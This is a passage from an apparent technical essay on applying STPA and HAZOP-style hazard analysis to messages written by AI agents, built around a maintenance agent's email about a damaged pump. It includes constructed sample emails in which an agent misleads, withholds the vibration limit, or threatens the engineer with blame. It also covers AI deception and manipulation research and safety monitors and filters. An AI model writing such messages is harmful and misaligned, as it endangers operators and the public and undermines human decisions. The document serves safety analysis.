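Aftab's fields hold facts, but messages also convey aims and urgency. A conference presentation by McDermott and Folds (2024), *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, splits an order into parts that include both. In their example, a chief executive tells the human resources director to hire someone within two months to run the company's data work, and to bring him the top three candidates within 30 days. The order contains an action (find and hire the person), a purpose (make the company more competitive) and an end state. It also contains what they call expressives, which convey the sender's attitude. These include urgency and the point that the final choice is the chief executive's own.

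McDermott and Folds place these parts in an STPA diagram as inputs to the person or machine that carries out the order. This lets an analyst record problems that a list of facts would miss. For example, applying "No" to the expressive about the final choice describes a director who hires the best candidate without asking. Applying "More" to urgency describes one who skips the reference checks. The presentation doesn't report a trial of the scheme. It is aimed partly at settings that don't allow open-ended conversation, for which McDermott and Folds want standard data structures that machines can read and people can understand.

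The tool-use proposal by Doshi and colleagues, the source of the calendar example, puts the structure in the data the agent uses to write an email. Each tool would have to label the data it returns, for example as private or public, and state what it can do. A program outside the agent would intercept every tool call and apply rules that block some flows of data, require others, allow some without asking the user, and refer the rest to the user. If a label showed that a calendar entry might contain personal information, the program could ask the user before the agent sent any email.

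The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to interpret the prose. A tool's output usually goes into the text the model works from and can influence everything it writes afterwards. The strictest policy would therefore forbid the agent from sending email once it had read the calendar. A milder one would hide the details of unrelated events before the model starts writing, so that it couldn't hint at a word like "treatment" that it had never seen.

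These rules would not help with the pump email, however, because the engineer is allowed to see all the data in it, and the danger comes from the limit it leaves out. Doshi and colleagues do have rules that require a flow, but they use them to ensure that everyone attending a meeting gets an email. To protect the engineer, such a rule would have to apply to the contents of the email and require any vibration reading to be sent with the limit.

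### The pump email in fields

To split the pump email into fields, the analyst can start from what the engineer needs to know to decide on a restart: the reading, the limit and the repair status. Each of these becomes a field, along with the recipient and a recommendation. A few of the resulting deviations are these:

| Field | Guideword | Deviation that could lead to H-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | Other than | The email goes to an engineer who is off duty |
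| Latest reading | Less | The email gives 4.1 mm/s when the reading was 7.1 |
| Latest reading | Other than | The email gives 0.0 mm/s, a reading from after the pump stopped |
| Running limit | No | The email does not give the limit |
| Running limit | More | The email gives 7.5 mm/s, the limit for a different pump |
| Repair status | Other than | The email reports a repair that nobody has made |
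| Recommendation | Reverse | The email recommends a restart when the pump should stay off |

The fourth row is the original email. Applying "no" to every field prompts the analyst to ask whether the email mentioned the limit, which the four standard types did not. The third row is a danger that someone who only reread the email might miss. A stopped pump does not vibrate, so a reading taken after the shutdown would be accurate and reassuring but useless.

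If the agent fills in a form with these fields instead of writing sentences, the number of possible messages also becomes manageable. Suppose that readings run from 0.0 to 20.0 mm/s in steps of 0.1, that a program looks up the limit and the recipient, and that the agent can enter only "yes" or "no" for the repair and "restart" or "keep off" for the recommendation. The number of different forms is

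201 × 2 × 2 = 804,

compared with about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. In 155 of the 804, the agent recommends a restart although the reading is above 4.5 mm/s and nobody has repaired the bearing. One rule blocks all 155. A second rule can compare the reading and the repair status with the sensor log and the maintenance records, to catch a form whose entries are consistent but false.

Splitting a message into fields is better than using a single entry for "provided", but the analysis is only as complete as the list of fields. An analyst who forgot the repair status would never apply a guideword to it, and the finished table would look just as thorough.

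### When the agent writes free text

Suppose the agent must cover all five fields but may choose its own words, and writes this to the right engineer:

> Good news, the pump is settling down. Vibration has fallen by a fifth since yesterday, to 7.1 mm/s (the limit is 4.5, and no repair is recorded). I don't recommend restarting it yet.

Every field in the message is present and correct, but an engineer with a nearly empty reservoir may still read "settling down" and "not yet" as a sign that a restart is a small risk. Those words don't belong to any field. If the analyst added a field for "overall impression", its value would be prose, and the only guideword for it would be "incorrect".

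Pumfrey's early tables show why the method works less well for free text. "Value" was a helpful prompt for a number or a yes/no signal because the data type determined the possible errors, some of which a program could detect. Any sentence is a valid value for a text field, so nothing is out of range and the receiving system can detect almost no errors. When a model writes freely, "value incorrect" covers a false reading, a missing limit, a leaked diagnosis and a misleading tone, much as "provided" does in STPA.

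The York thesis does not show otherwise, because both of its systems sort what patients say into intents and slots and reply from templates. Aftab leaves agents built on large language models to future work, but suggests that the broad categories of failure will still apply to them and that analysts will need new ways to deal with fabricated medical information. Aftab also proposes applying SHARD or HAZOP to the flows between the model, its instructions and the documents it uses.

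The agent could instead write freely, and a second program could extract the fields from its text. Most of Hinata's hazardous failures began at this kind of step, though Hinata's software was processing patients' speech over the phone. Current language models are far more accurate than the classifiers in the York systems, and would rarely get 7.1 or 4.5 wrong in an email as short as this one. But extraction can only recover the fields that somebody has defined, so it would pass the "settling down" email, in which all five values are correct.

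### Restricting important messages to forms

Defenders of fields can answer that designers don't have to let the agent write freely when the stakes are high. Aircraft collision warnings already use a small fixed vocabulary. Aftab recommends buttons or menus instead of free text where a patient's query could be critical to safety, and designers can restrict an agent's output in the same way. Doshi and colleagues suggest that developers might let emails that follow approved templates go out without confirmation. This answer is persuasive for the pump, because the engineer needs only three facts before deciding on a restart, and a form presents them more clearly than a paragraph would.

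However, a form can convey only what its designers expected. If the maintenance agent notices from a camera image that oil is leaking under the pump, and the form has no field for leaks, the engineer won't hear about it. The form then causes the kind of omission it was meant to prevent. A box for remarks would solve this, but the agent could then write phrases like "settling down" again.

Flexibility is often the reason for using an agent. The calendar agent is more useful than a fixed program partly because it can negotiate a new meeting time by email, which is hard to do with a form. Doshi and colleagues accept some loss of autonomy and usefulness in return for guarantees. They also warn against relying on the user to approve whatever falls outside the rules, since people who see too many confirmation requests stop reading them.

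Designers also have to know in advance which messages are important enough to need a form. Messages that give an insulin dose or advise on restarting a damaged pump clearly are. The calendar agent's email was a routine notice about a moved meeting, and few designers would have required a form for it.

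## The view that content needs its own guidewords

Every field in the "settling down" email was correct, yet the email could persuade a tired engineer to restart a damaged pump. A third way to analyse messages is to ask how each one affects its reader. The analyst keeps STPA's four types and adds three guidewords under "provided". A message is misleading if it causes a false belief, withholding if it leaves out information the reader needs to decide, and pressuring if it influences the decision by means other than relevant reasons.

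Nobody seems to have published these three words as a set of guidewords, for STPA or any other method. The set was constructed from research into human error, the philosophy of language and consumer law.

### The nearest published guidewords

*X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) adapts HAZOP to look for ethical hazards in robots that assist people at home. One of its two word lists has six words for improving written descriptions of a robot, so that people without technical training can take part in the analysis. "Never" means that the text never conveys a piece of information clearly enough, and "too much" means that it stresses something so much that the reader's attention suffers. These six words are the closest thing to guidewords for prose, but they are meant to improve writing, and Menon and colleagues tried them on short fiction.

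The other list has eight words, such as "more", "late" and "opposite", for comparing what a robot does with what its user expects. Five university researchers and 13 school pupils applied them to three functions that all involve messages to a person: reminding the user to take medicine, offering a lonely user a video call, and suggesting stretching exercises. They found hazards including the user believing the robot is monitoring them when it isn't, and the user feeling intimidated by it.

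*Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) reports that deception came up in the researchers' workshop when the group applied "opposite". General guidewords can therefore lead people to content problems, but no prompt made the group look for deception. The group ran out of time before trying every combination, and its members found the free discussion afterwards more useful than the guidewords. According to *Stories and Computing*, a website about the method, analysts can also apply the method to an AI without a body. Watson, in *HCI HAZOP*, similarly rewrote the descriptions of HAZOP's guidewords to bring out harm to people, and tried the new descriptions in two online workshops.

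Stringfellow, an STPA researcher, used "pressures" as a guideword in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (2010). She grouped the circumstances that had led people to act unsafely in accident reports from aviation, energy, manufacturing and medicine, and stopped adding guidewords when she needed no more to classify new accidents. The other eight include "communication", "training" and "resources". Her "pressures" cover deadlines, pay, politics and anything else that bears on the person deciding. For the pump, an analyst using that guideword would find the shrinking reservoir and perhaps a bonus for avoiding outages, but not necessarily the email, which might add pressure of its own. The remedies differ too, since the utility can change a bonus scheme without changing the agent.

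Aviation regulators already separate misleading information from missing information. *AC 25-11B* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on cockpit displays, lists the loss of a display and a misleading display as different failures. A display is misleading if it shows an error that the crew would find hard to detect and would assume to be correct. For the aircraft's pitch and roll, the guidance rates misleading information on both main displays as catastrophic, but the loss of both as less severe if the standby display still works. Misleading information is not always rated worse, however. For heading, the loss of every display is catastrophic, while misleading information on both pilots' main displays is rated less severe.

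A pilot can see that a display has gone blank, and the FAA recommends that designers blank out a value known to be wrong or put an X through it. But an email that leaves out the vibration limit looks complete. Information left out of prose is therefore about as hard to notice as a misleading instrument, and an analyst shouldn't assume that omissions are less serious.

The FAA's guidance has no category for pressure, presumably because an instrument such as an altimeter doesn't repeatedly urge a pilot to act. Even the definition of "misleading" was hard to settle, although the information in question was mostly numerical instrument readings. Committee minutes published by the FAA describe parts of an extensive discussion of the definition as complex and controversial.

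Studies that apply STPA to AI don't classify message content any more finely. Carlucci and colleagues analyse the chat commands that an engineer types to a coding agent. They consider cases where the engineer gives no command when the agent is off course, gives one when it is working normally, or gives one too early or too late. None of these cases concerns the command's content. Barrett and colleagues list deception, along with goals and capabilities, among the things about an AI that its human controller may fail to understand, but they don't divide deception into types.

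### Deriving the words from the reader's control loop

An analyst can derive the three words from STPA's account of why controllers issue unsafe commands, since the duty engineer is a controller. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons: the controller may physically fail, its process model may be wrong, its way of choosing commands may be flawed, or another controller may have sent it an unsafe command. An email will rarely cause an engineer to physically fail, but it can lead to an unsafe command in any of the other three ways.

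Two of their four causes of a wrong process model are wrong information and correct information that is misread. Both produce a false belief, and a message that produces a false belief is misleading. The other two causes are information that doesn't arrive in time and information that exists nowhere. Both leave the controller without something it needs, as a withholding message does. If nobody keeps a repair record, for example, the agent can still withhold information by failing to tell the engineer that no record exists.

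Pressure affects the choice itself. Leveson and Thomas note that training, procedures and past experience shape how people decide, but give little detail on how a message could do so. Harrington (2025) goes further in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, a master's thesis supervised by Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Her model of a human controller has six parts: responsibilities, a mental model, the processing of new information, goals, a way of making decisions, and inputs from other people and the surroundings. A machine's response to an input depends on its current state. For example, a vending machine releases a drink only after payment. In Harrington's model, a person's response depends on their current goal instead. Two doctors with the same information about a patient may choose different treatments because one wants to cut costs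 and the other wants to stay on good terms with a drug company.

A message can therefore change the engineer's decision by changing the goal from protecting the pump to avoiding blame, even if every belief about the pump stays correct. Harrington's thesis provides dozens of prompts for explaining an unsafe action, and several describe this kind of effect. A superior's message may change what the controller is trying to achieve. A controller with less time than usual may fall back on a simpler mental model that leaves out important factors. A controller who has suffered for questioning instructions may carry out an unsafe instruction.

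She also sorts explanations into four classes, following a recent method of Thomas's. The first two separate pressure from the other problems. In class one, the controller has correct information about the state of the system but acts unsafely anyway, like an engineer who knows that the bearing is damaged but is pressured into restarting the pump. In class two, the controller's information about that state is inadequate, as when an engineer restarts the pump after an email that misleads or withholds information. The remaining classes cover what happens after the engineer has acted, such as a restart command that gets lost on its way to the pump.

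*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) uses much the same model of a human controller. It divides the updating of a mental model into perception, comprehension and projection, three levels taken from the engineer Mica Endsley's work on situation awareness. In the pump example, an email can cause an error at each level. An engineer never perceives a limit that the email omits. One who reads "down 20%" perceives the figure but may not comprehend that the vibration is still too high. The phrase "settling down" affects projection, because it suggests that vibration will keep falling after a restart.

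The constructed guidewords, with a question for each, are these:

| Guideword | Effect on the reader | Part of the human controller | Question for the analyst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading | Corrupts a belief | Mental model | What false belief could a reader form, even if every statement is true? |
| Withholding | Starves a belief of information | Information processing | What does the decision need that the message omits, buries or fails to mark as unknown? |
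| Pressuring | Acts on the choice itself | Goals and decision-making | What could move the reader to act, apart from reasons that bear on the decision? |

The content guidewords are subcategories of "provided". Leveson and Thomas allow such subcategories, so the four types remain complete. Harrington also keeps the four types, but she leaves the quality of an action until the fourth step, when the analyst explains how losses occur. In one of her examples, a regulator either audits a company or doesn't, and the analyst deals with a careless audit in that later step. The same reasoning would apply to a careless email. With the content guidewords, the analyst considers the email in the third step, where the problem can be turned into a rule for the agent.

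### How true statements mislead

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people learn more from a sentence than it literally states. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them, and he described cooperation with four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not assert what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
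- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Suppose the agent writes "The night shift dealt with the pump at 03:10." This is true, although the night shift only switched the pump off. But the engineer assumes that the agent is being relevant and giving enough information, and expects a cooperative writer to mention any remaining damage. The engineer therefore concludes that somebody has repaired the bearing. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature. The reasoning is sensible, and a careful reader may be more likely to reach the conclusion than a careless one.

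In *Information Manipulation Theory* (1992), the communication researcher Steven McCornack proposed that messages deceive by covertly violating one or more of the maxims. A lie violates quality, a half-truth violates quantity, an evasive change of subject violates relation, and a deliberately vague answer violates manner. The violation deceives because it is hidden. If the agent writes "I have no information about repairs", it gives less than the engineer wants, but the engineer can see the gap and phone the night shift. If the agent doesn't mention repairs, the engineer keeps assuming that the email contains everything important. An agent can therefore fix many withholding messages without knowing the missing fact, by stating that it is missing, just as an X marks a failed display.

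The maxims don't match the guidewords one to one. Violations of quality usually mislead and violations of quantity usually withhold, but an irrelevant or obscure sentence can do either. An analyst could instead use Grice's four maxims as guidewords, which would distinguish more ways information can fail. They would still miss pressure, because they describe an exchange of information, and an agent can bully the engineer with an email that is true, complete, relevant and clear.

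Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues give a more exact definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), which models AI systems with causal diagrams. One agent deceives another about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. It intentionally causes the other agent to believe the proposition.
2. The proposition is false.
3. It does not itself believe the proposition.

They define belief by behaviour, so the definition also applies to machines. Roughly, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would if it observed that the proposition was true, and would act differently if it observed that it was false. This is useful to an analyst, who can't observe what an engineer thinks. Suppose the engineer restarts the pump after the "dealt with" email. If the engineer would also have restarted it on seeing a completed repair, but would have left it off on seeing that nobody had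 touched the bearing, then on this definition the engineer believed the repair had been done.

Unlike "deceptive", the guideword "misleading" covers any message that gives someone a false belief, whatever the agent intends or believes. An agent that mistakenly believes what its email says about the repair is not deceiving anyone, but the email is as dangerous as a deceptive one.

### What counts as pressure

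Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups their accounts into three. On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as a subliminal image is supposed to. On another, it is trickery that induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion. On the third, it is pressure that goes beyond rational persuasion but stops short of coercion, such as nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail.

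Trickery about facts already falls under "misleading". The pressuring guideword has to cover most of what remains. It also has to cover coercion, because an engineer who restarts the pump under an open threat does just as much damage to it. The bypassing account fits an email least well, since people normally think about what they read, but it is still useful because it suggests asking whether the message would work on someone who had time to consider it.

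Carroll, Chan and colleagues surveyed definitions of manipulation by AI in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) and found that they depend on four things: whether the system has an incentive to change the person's behaviour, whether it intends to, whether it does so covertly, and whether the person is harmed. In an STPA analysis, the link to a hazard already covers harm. Incentives and intent explain why the agent sent the message, so they belong among the causes in the fourth step. An agent that earned a reward for every hour of pump operation would have an incentive to push for a restart, and the analyst should record that. Covertness affects whether the reader can resist, and so how well the reader's judgement works as a safeguard.

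"Pressuring" is therefore broader than "manipulative". A blunt threat isn't covert, and many definitions of manipulation would exclude it.

Analysts need to assess urgent statements carefully, because urgency can be a good reason to act. "The reservoir will be empty by nine" makes an engineer hurry, but it is true and relevant to the decision. An agent that left it out to keep the engineer calm would be withholding information. But "Everyone else on the rota would have restarted it by now" contains no information about the pump or the water supply. The analyst has to judge whether a statement gives a reason for or against the action, not whether it makes the reader uncomfortable.

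### The same division in consumer law

European consumer law has used a similar division for two decades. Directive 2005/29/EC, which bans unfair commercial practices in the European Union, covers misleading actions in Article 6, misleading omissions in Article 7 and aggressive practices in Articles 8 and 9. Formally, it has only two main categories, misleading and aggressive practices, because it treats omissions as a kind of misleading practice.

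Under Article 6, a practice can be misleading "even if the information is factually correct", if its overall presentation is likely to deceive. Article 7 covers the omission of material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. Hiding that information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as omitting it. Article 8 covers harassment, coercion and undue influence, and Article 9 lists signs of them, including threatening language, persistence, the timing of an approach and the use of a person's misfortune.

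In all three categories, the practice must cause the average consumer, or be likely to cause them, to make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made. A false statement that couldn't affect anyone's choice does not meet this test. The test is close to STPA's requirement that every unsafe control action lead to a hazard, since both leave out harmless faults.

The directive also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to apply the test to them. The list adopted in 2005 had 23 misleading practices and eight aggressive ones. One of the aggressive practices is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. Lawmakers banned this claim even though it may well be true, which shows that they saw pressure as a wrong distinct from falsehood. An engineering team could keep a similar list. After analysing a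 few dozen emails, the water utility might ban any mention of who will get the blame, whatever the context.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is narrower. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has no separate provision for omissions, and a maintenance agent that carelessly left out a vibration limit would hardly be using a "purposefully" deceptive technique. The older directive is the better model for a safety analyst, because most dangerous emails will probably result from carelessness.

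Lawmakers arrived at these categories, but engineers may not find them useful. An analyst has to imagine a message before applying the categories to it, while a court applies them to a message that somebody has already complained about.

### Three versions of the pump email

The three constructed emails below each show one guideword as cleanly as possible. As before, the last reading was 7.1 mm/s, the limit is 4.5 mm/s, and nobody has repaired the bearing.

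| Guideword | Email |
| --- | --- |
| Misleading | "The night shift dealt with the pump at 03:10. The last reading before that was 7.1 mm/s (limit 4.5)." |
| Withholding | "The pump has been off since 03:10. The reservoir will be empty by nine." |
| Pressuring | "The last reading was 7.1 mm/s (limit 4.5), and nobody has repaired the bearing. If the district runs dry, I will have to report that you chose to leave the pump off." |

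The misleading email gives the reading and the limit, but an engineer who believes a repair was made will think the reading is out of date. The withholding email doesn't mention the bearing, so it gives no false impression of it. The pressuring email contains every fact the engineer needs to leave the pump off, but also a reason to fear doing so.

Each can be written as a complete unsafe control action. The guideword helps the analyst find the entry, and the specific content then goes into the control action:

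| Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The maintenance agent | provides | a status email that implies a repair | while the last reading is above the limit and nobody has repaired the bearing | H-1 |
| The maintenance agent | provides | a status email that omits the reading, the limit and the lack of a repair | while the last reading is above the limit and nobody has repaired the bearing | H-1 |
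| The maintenance agent | provides | a status email that threatens the engineer with blame for leaving the pump off | while the last reading is above the limit and nobody has repaired the bearing | H-1 |

All three entries meet the requirements of Leveson and Thomas. The context is the actual situation, and no entry mentions the engineer's false belief or what happens to the pump. Inverting the entries gives rules that don't conflict with the duty to warn the engineer: the agent must not imply a repair that nobody has made, must give the reading, the limit and the repair status, and must not mention blame.

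An analyst who had split the email into fields would also have found the withholding email and noticed that the misleading one has no repair status, but would have found nothing wrong with the facts in the pressuring email. The content guidewords add most when the problem is what an email implies or how it pressures the reader. A list of fields is at least as good for finding missing facts, and a program can check it more easily.

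The entry "provides a misleading email [H-1]" would not be enough, because it is as uninformative as "provides a status email", and the developers would learn nothing from the rule "must not mislead".

### Messages the three words miss or share

The clearest example of harm that the three content guidewords miss is the calendar agent's email telling colleagues why the user had a medical appointment. The email didn't mislead the colleagues, withhold anything they needed or pressure them. The guidewords all describe ways a message leads its reader into a bad decision, and the colleagues made no decision. The guidewords also miss an abusive reply that distresses a customer, and accurate instructions given to someone who intends to commit a crime. HAZOP's "as well as" would catch the email's disclosure, so an analyst who relies on the content guidewords should keep that guideword or add a fourth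 content guideword, such as "disclosing".

Flattery fits the guidewords, though awkwardly. "You know this pump better than any sensor does" might give an engineer false confidence, which would make it misleading. If the engineer really is an expert, the sentence may still sway them by making a cautious decision feel like an admission of weakness. The definition of pressuring covers this, since vanity isn't a relevant reason, but few people who see the word "pressuring" will think of compliments. The analyst's question is therefore about what could "move" the reader, and a working list should include flattery as an example.

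Overload is easier to classify. If the agent sends 40 pages with the limit on page 31, it has technically supplied the limit, but burying a fact has the same effect as leaving it out. Article 7 of the consumer directive treats the two in the same way. Harrington points out that people can attend to only part of what reaches them and too much information makes decisions worse, especially under stress. One of her prompts describes an instruction buried in less important material. The analyst should ask what an engineer will take in during the time available, rather than what the text contains.

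A true and complete message can also come at a bad moment. If it comes after the restart, STPA's timing type already covers it. If it comes while the engineer is dealing with a burst main, the engineer may ignore it. Leveson and Thomas list being busy with another task as one reason a controller ignores correct information. Timing can also pressure the engineer. If an agent holds back its request for a decision until two minutes before a night shift ends, the engineer has a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the pump.

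Harrington's first component, responsibilities, is another test. Suppose the agent adds "The control room has also received this warning", and the engineer pays less attention to the rest of the message because he or she assumes the control room will block any restart. One of Harrington's prompts describes a person who knows that something needs doing but believes it is a colleague's job. The content guidewords can handle this as a false belief about other people, but only if the analyst remembers to consider the engineer's beliefs about colleagues as well as about pumps.

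Some messages fit more than one guideword. The original pump email withheld the limit and so misled the engineer about the pump's recovery. A false deadline both misleads and pressures people, and the directive's blacklist includes one version of it, the claim that an offer is about to end, among the misleading practices. Stringfellow accepted such overlaps in her own list, where a tool might also count as a resource, because she wanted words that would reveal problems. For that purpose, an overlap only adds a duplicate entry.

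An analyst who needs a single label can choose it by how the message would be fixed. The message is withholding if adding a fact would make it safe, misleading if the analyst has to correct or reword something, and pressuring if the facts are all present and correct but the analyst has to delete something. The original pump email is withholding, because adding the sentence about the limit makes it safe. A false deadline is misleading, because the analyst would correct it rather than delete it, since the true deadline would be a relevant reason.

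### Whether the agent has to mean it

In everyday speech, all three words suggest a motive. People who withhold something usually know they are doing it, and people who pressure somebody usually want something. Whether a language model has intentions in this sense is disputed, and analysts could not complete a table if they had to settle that question first.

STPA doesn't require this. A brake command from the Autobrake during takeoff is unsafe whatever caused it, and the analyst looks for the cause in the fourth step. The content guidewords can work the same way if the analyst defines them by the message's effect on the reader. The FAA already uses "misleading" this way for instruments, without attributing motives to them.

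Courts have also judged messages misleading without requiring intent. In a 2015 case against the cable company UPC before the EU's Court of Justice, a Hungarian customer had asked what period his last bill covered. The company gave him the wrong date, he timed his cancellation to match, and he received an extra bill. The court held that this was a misleading practice, even though the error was honest, the message went to only one person, and he could have found the right date himself. He was in much the same position as the engineer who could have looked up the vibration limit.

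Dropping intent, however, means that different causes can produce the same entry in the table. An agent that leaves out the limit because its template is too short needs a new template. An agent that leaves it out because its training rewarded messages that led to restarts will probably find another way to encourage restarts after the template is changed. The guidewords help the analyst find the dangerous message but not explain it, so the analyst has to distinguish these causes in the fourth step by considering incentives and intent.

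### Every message leaves something out

The most serious objection to the guideword "withholding" is that every message leaves out most of what it could include. The pump email didn't mention the motor's temperature, the pump's age, the weather or the manufacturer's name. If any omission counts, the guideword applies to every email, and an agent that tried to avoid withholding anything would send the 40 pages.

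The directive avoids this problem by counting only information that the consumer needs for the decision. An analyst can make the same idea precise. Let m be a message and f a fact that it omits, and let d(m) be the choice that best serves the engineer's aims, given what the engineer believes after reading m. The omitted fact is relevant if adding it changes that choice:

d(m + f) ≠ d(m).

Suppose a wrecked pump would cost the utility 100 units, and leaving the pump off would cost 20 for water tankers. If the engineer thinks a restart has probability p of wrecking the pump, the expected cost of restarting is 100p. Restarting is the better choice when 100p is less than 20, so when p is below 0.2.

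After reading that vibration has fallen from 8.9 to 7.1 mm/s, the engineer might put p at 0.1 and restart the pump, at an expected cost of 10. Learning that the limit is 4.5 might raise p to 0.9 and the expected cost of restarting to 90. The engineer would then leave the pump off, so the limit is relevant. Learning that the motor temperature is normal might lower p to 0.08, but the engineer would restart either way, so the agent can leave the temperature out.

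Testing one fact at a time can go wrong. An engineer who learns the limit may assume that somebody has since repaired the bearing, and one who learns that nobody has repaired it may assume that it never needed repair. Neither fact alone would stop a restart, so the test would reject both, although together they would keep the pump off. A better test compares the message with everything the agent could find out, K:

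d(m) = d(K).

A message that passes the test leads to the same choice as full information would, so the agent can stop adding facts once the choices match. The test doesn't detect pressure, because d(m) is the best choice given the engineer's aims and beliefs, and a frightened engineer may choose something else.

Applying the standard takes more than arithmetic, because p depends on who is reading. The directive assumes an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and attentive. STPA assumes the worst case, in which somebody can misread any sentence. Taken literally, that would make every message misleading and bring back the original objection. A workable compromise is to assume the worst reader and conditions that the utility could reasonably expect. That includes a new engineer at the end of a night shift with the reservoir running low, but not an engineer who cannot tell that 7.1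 is greater than 4.5.

The analyst also has to know what decision the message is for. The utility knows that the duty engineer is deciding on a restart, but when someone asks a general chatbot about pump vibration, the analyst may not know what that person will do next. One message can serve several decisions. If the agent copies its status email to the planner who orders water tankers, the email has to pass the test for both decisions. The planner needs to know when the reservoir will run dry and how long the repair will take, and may not need the vibration limit.

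## The view that a message should be judged by where it leads

Under the fourth option, the analyst asks what could happen once somebody has read the message, whatever its wording, and treats it as unsafe if a hazard could follow. The pump emails that imply a repair, omit the limit or threaten blame are then all unsafe because an engineer who reads them might restart a damaged pump. The analyst would also catch the calendar agent's email, which the content guidewords missed.

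This approach at first looks like a mistake in an STPA table, because "Provides an email that leads to a restart" gives an outcome instead of a context. Developers could derive from it only the rule that the agent must not send emails that lead to bad outcomes. To apply this rule, somebody has to predict how readers will respond before the agent sends anything.

### Conversation as a game

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, borrow a way of making such predictions from control engineering. A car that accelerates towards a traffic jam hasn't hit anything yet, but a moment later no amount of braking may save it. They argue that an AI's utterance can be unsafe in the same way, and they model a conversation as a game between the AI and a person. The state of the game has three parts:

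z = (s, x, h)

Here s is the true state of the world, x is the AI's internal state (such as a language model's encoding of the conversation so far), and h is the person's internal state, meaning their beliefs and intents. At each turn the AI takes an action a, such as a sentence, and the person takes an action u, such as a reply or a purchase. Each part of the state then changes, with a prime marking the new value:

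s′ = f(s, a, u)

h′ = g(h, a, u, o)

x′ = k(x, a, u, q)

The person's observations are o and the AI's are q. In the pump example, s includes the vibration and whether the pump is running, and h includes what the engineer believes about the bearing. The maintenance agent's email affects s only by changing h, which in turn changes the engineer's next action.

The AI can't observe h and sees only part of s, so it has to judge safety from x. The designers give it a failure set F, which contains every internal state in which the AI judges that the interaction may have violated one of the person's critical needs, for example through injury, financial ruin or psychological harm. F serves much the same purpose as STPA's list of hazards. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest building F from designers' rules, common sense, users' explicit feedback and what the AI infers about a particular user.

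The safe set Ω contains the starting points from which the AI can always avoid failure:

Ω = {x₀ : some AI policy keeps x outside F at every later time, for every allowed human policy}

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the current state. To find Ω, the designers imagine an adversary who chooses the person's worst allowed response at every turn. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from failure, with negative values inside F. The value of a starting point is then

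V(x₀) = max over AI policies, min over human policies, of the smallest ℓ(x) at any later time.

V measures how close the conversation comes to failure if the AI acts as well as it can to avoid failure and the person responds in the worst possible way. Ω is the set of starting points where V is zero or more.

An AI that always played this game would be safe but would rarely help anyone. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore propose a filter that leaves the AI alone for as long as possible. It has three parts:

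- A fallback policy, which pursues only safety
- A monitor, which checks whether the fallback could still prevent failure after the AI's proposed message
- An intervention scheme, which sends the message if it passes the check and otherwise replaces it

The paper gives a theorem for this filter. If the conversation starts in a state that the monitor correctly judges safe, and the person stays within the allowed behaviour, the conversation never enters F, whatever the AI is trying to achieve. The theorem depends on an accurate monitor and on the designers' choice of which human behaviour to allow, but not on any list of dangerous wordings.

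### The child, the microwave and the metal bowl

In the main example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot is about to tell the child to take a bowl. This is ordinary advice, and even a metal bowl is harmless on a kitchen counter. But the child may put the bowl in the microwave later in the conversation, so the filter would replace the advice with an instruction to take a microwave-safe bowl.

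Whether the filter has to step in this early depends on what the child might do next. The table applies the definition of the safe set to three assumptions:

| Assumption about the child | "Take a bowl" | "Take a microwave-safe bowl" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waits for each instruction and follows it | Safe, because the chatbot can still warn about metal before the microwave step | Safe |
| Follows instructions but may run ahead | Unsafe | Safe |
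| May do anything at all | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The same sentence is safe to say to a patient child but unsafe to say to an impatient one, and nobody could tell this by analysing its wording. If the child may do anything, saying nothing is also unsafe, because the child could microwave a metal bowl without any advice.

Bajcsy and Fisac also showed GPT-4 a similar conversation about popcorn and asked whether the user might have come to harm. GPT-4 replied that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. This evidence, which they call anecdotal, suggests that a language model can supply common-sense entries for the failure set, but recognising a danger when asked is easier than foreseeing it while giving advice.

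### Learning a filter from outcomes

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, a study that Bajcsy and Fisac co-authored, built such a filter and called it ReGuard. It is a small language model (Llama 3.2, with a billion parameters) that reads a description of the situation and learns by trial and error in a simulator. It gives each action a score:

Q(x, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max Q(x′, a′)}

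Here a′ is the next action and γ is 0.99, so the second term matters most. That term is the smaller of two distances from failure, the one right after this action and the smallest one reached later if the filter chooses the best actions. The score therefore depends on the worst moment, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a long good stretch can make up for a crash. A negative score means the filter should replace the action. Nobody has to label any text as safe or unsafe, because the simulator shows what happened.

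In the main test, a model steered a simulated car past two obstacles using only a written description of the scene. ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a controller that knew the car's exact position. The best of the language models not trained for the task, GPT-5 on its minimal thinking setting, reached it in 39.5%. Those models are now old and were given little time to reason, so the gap may not hold for current ones. ReGuard's monitor also identified only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback couldn't recover.

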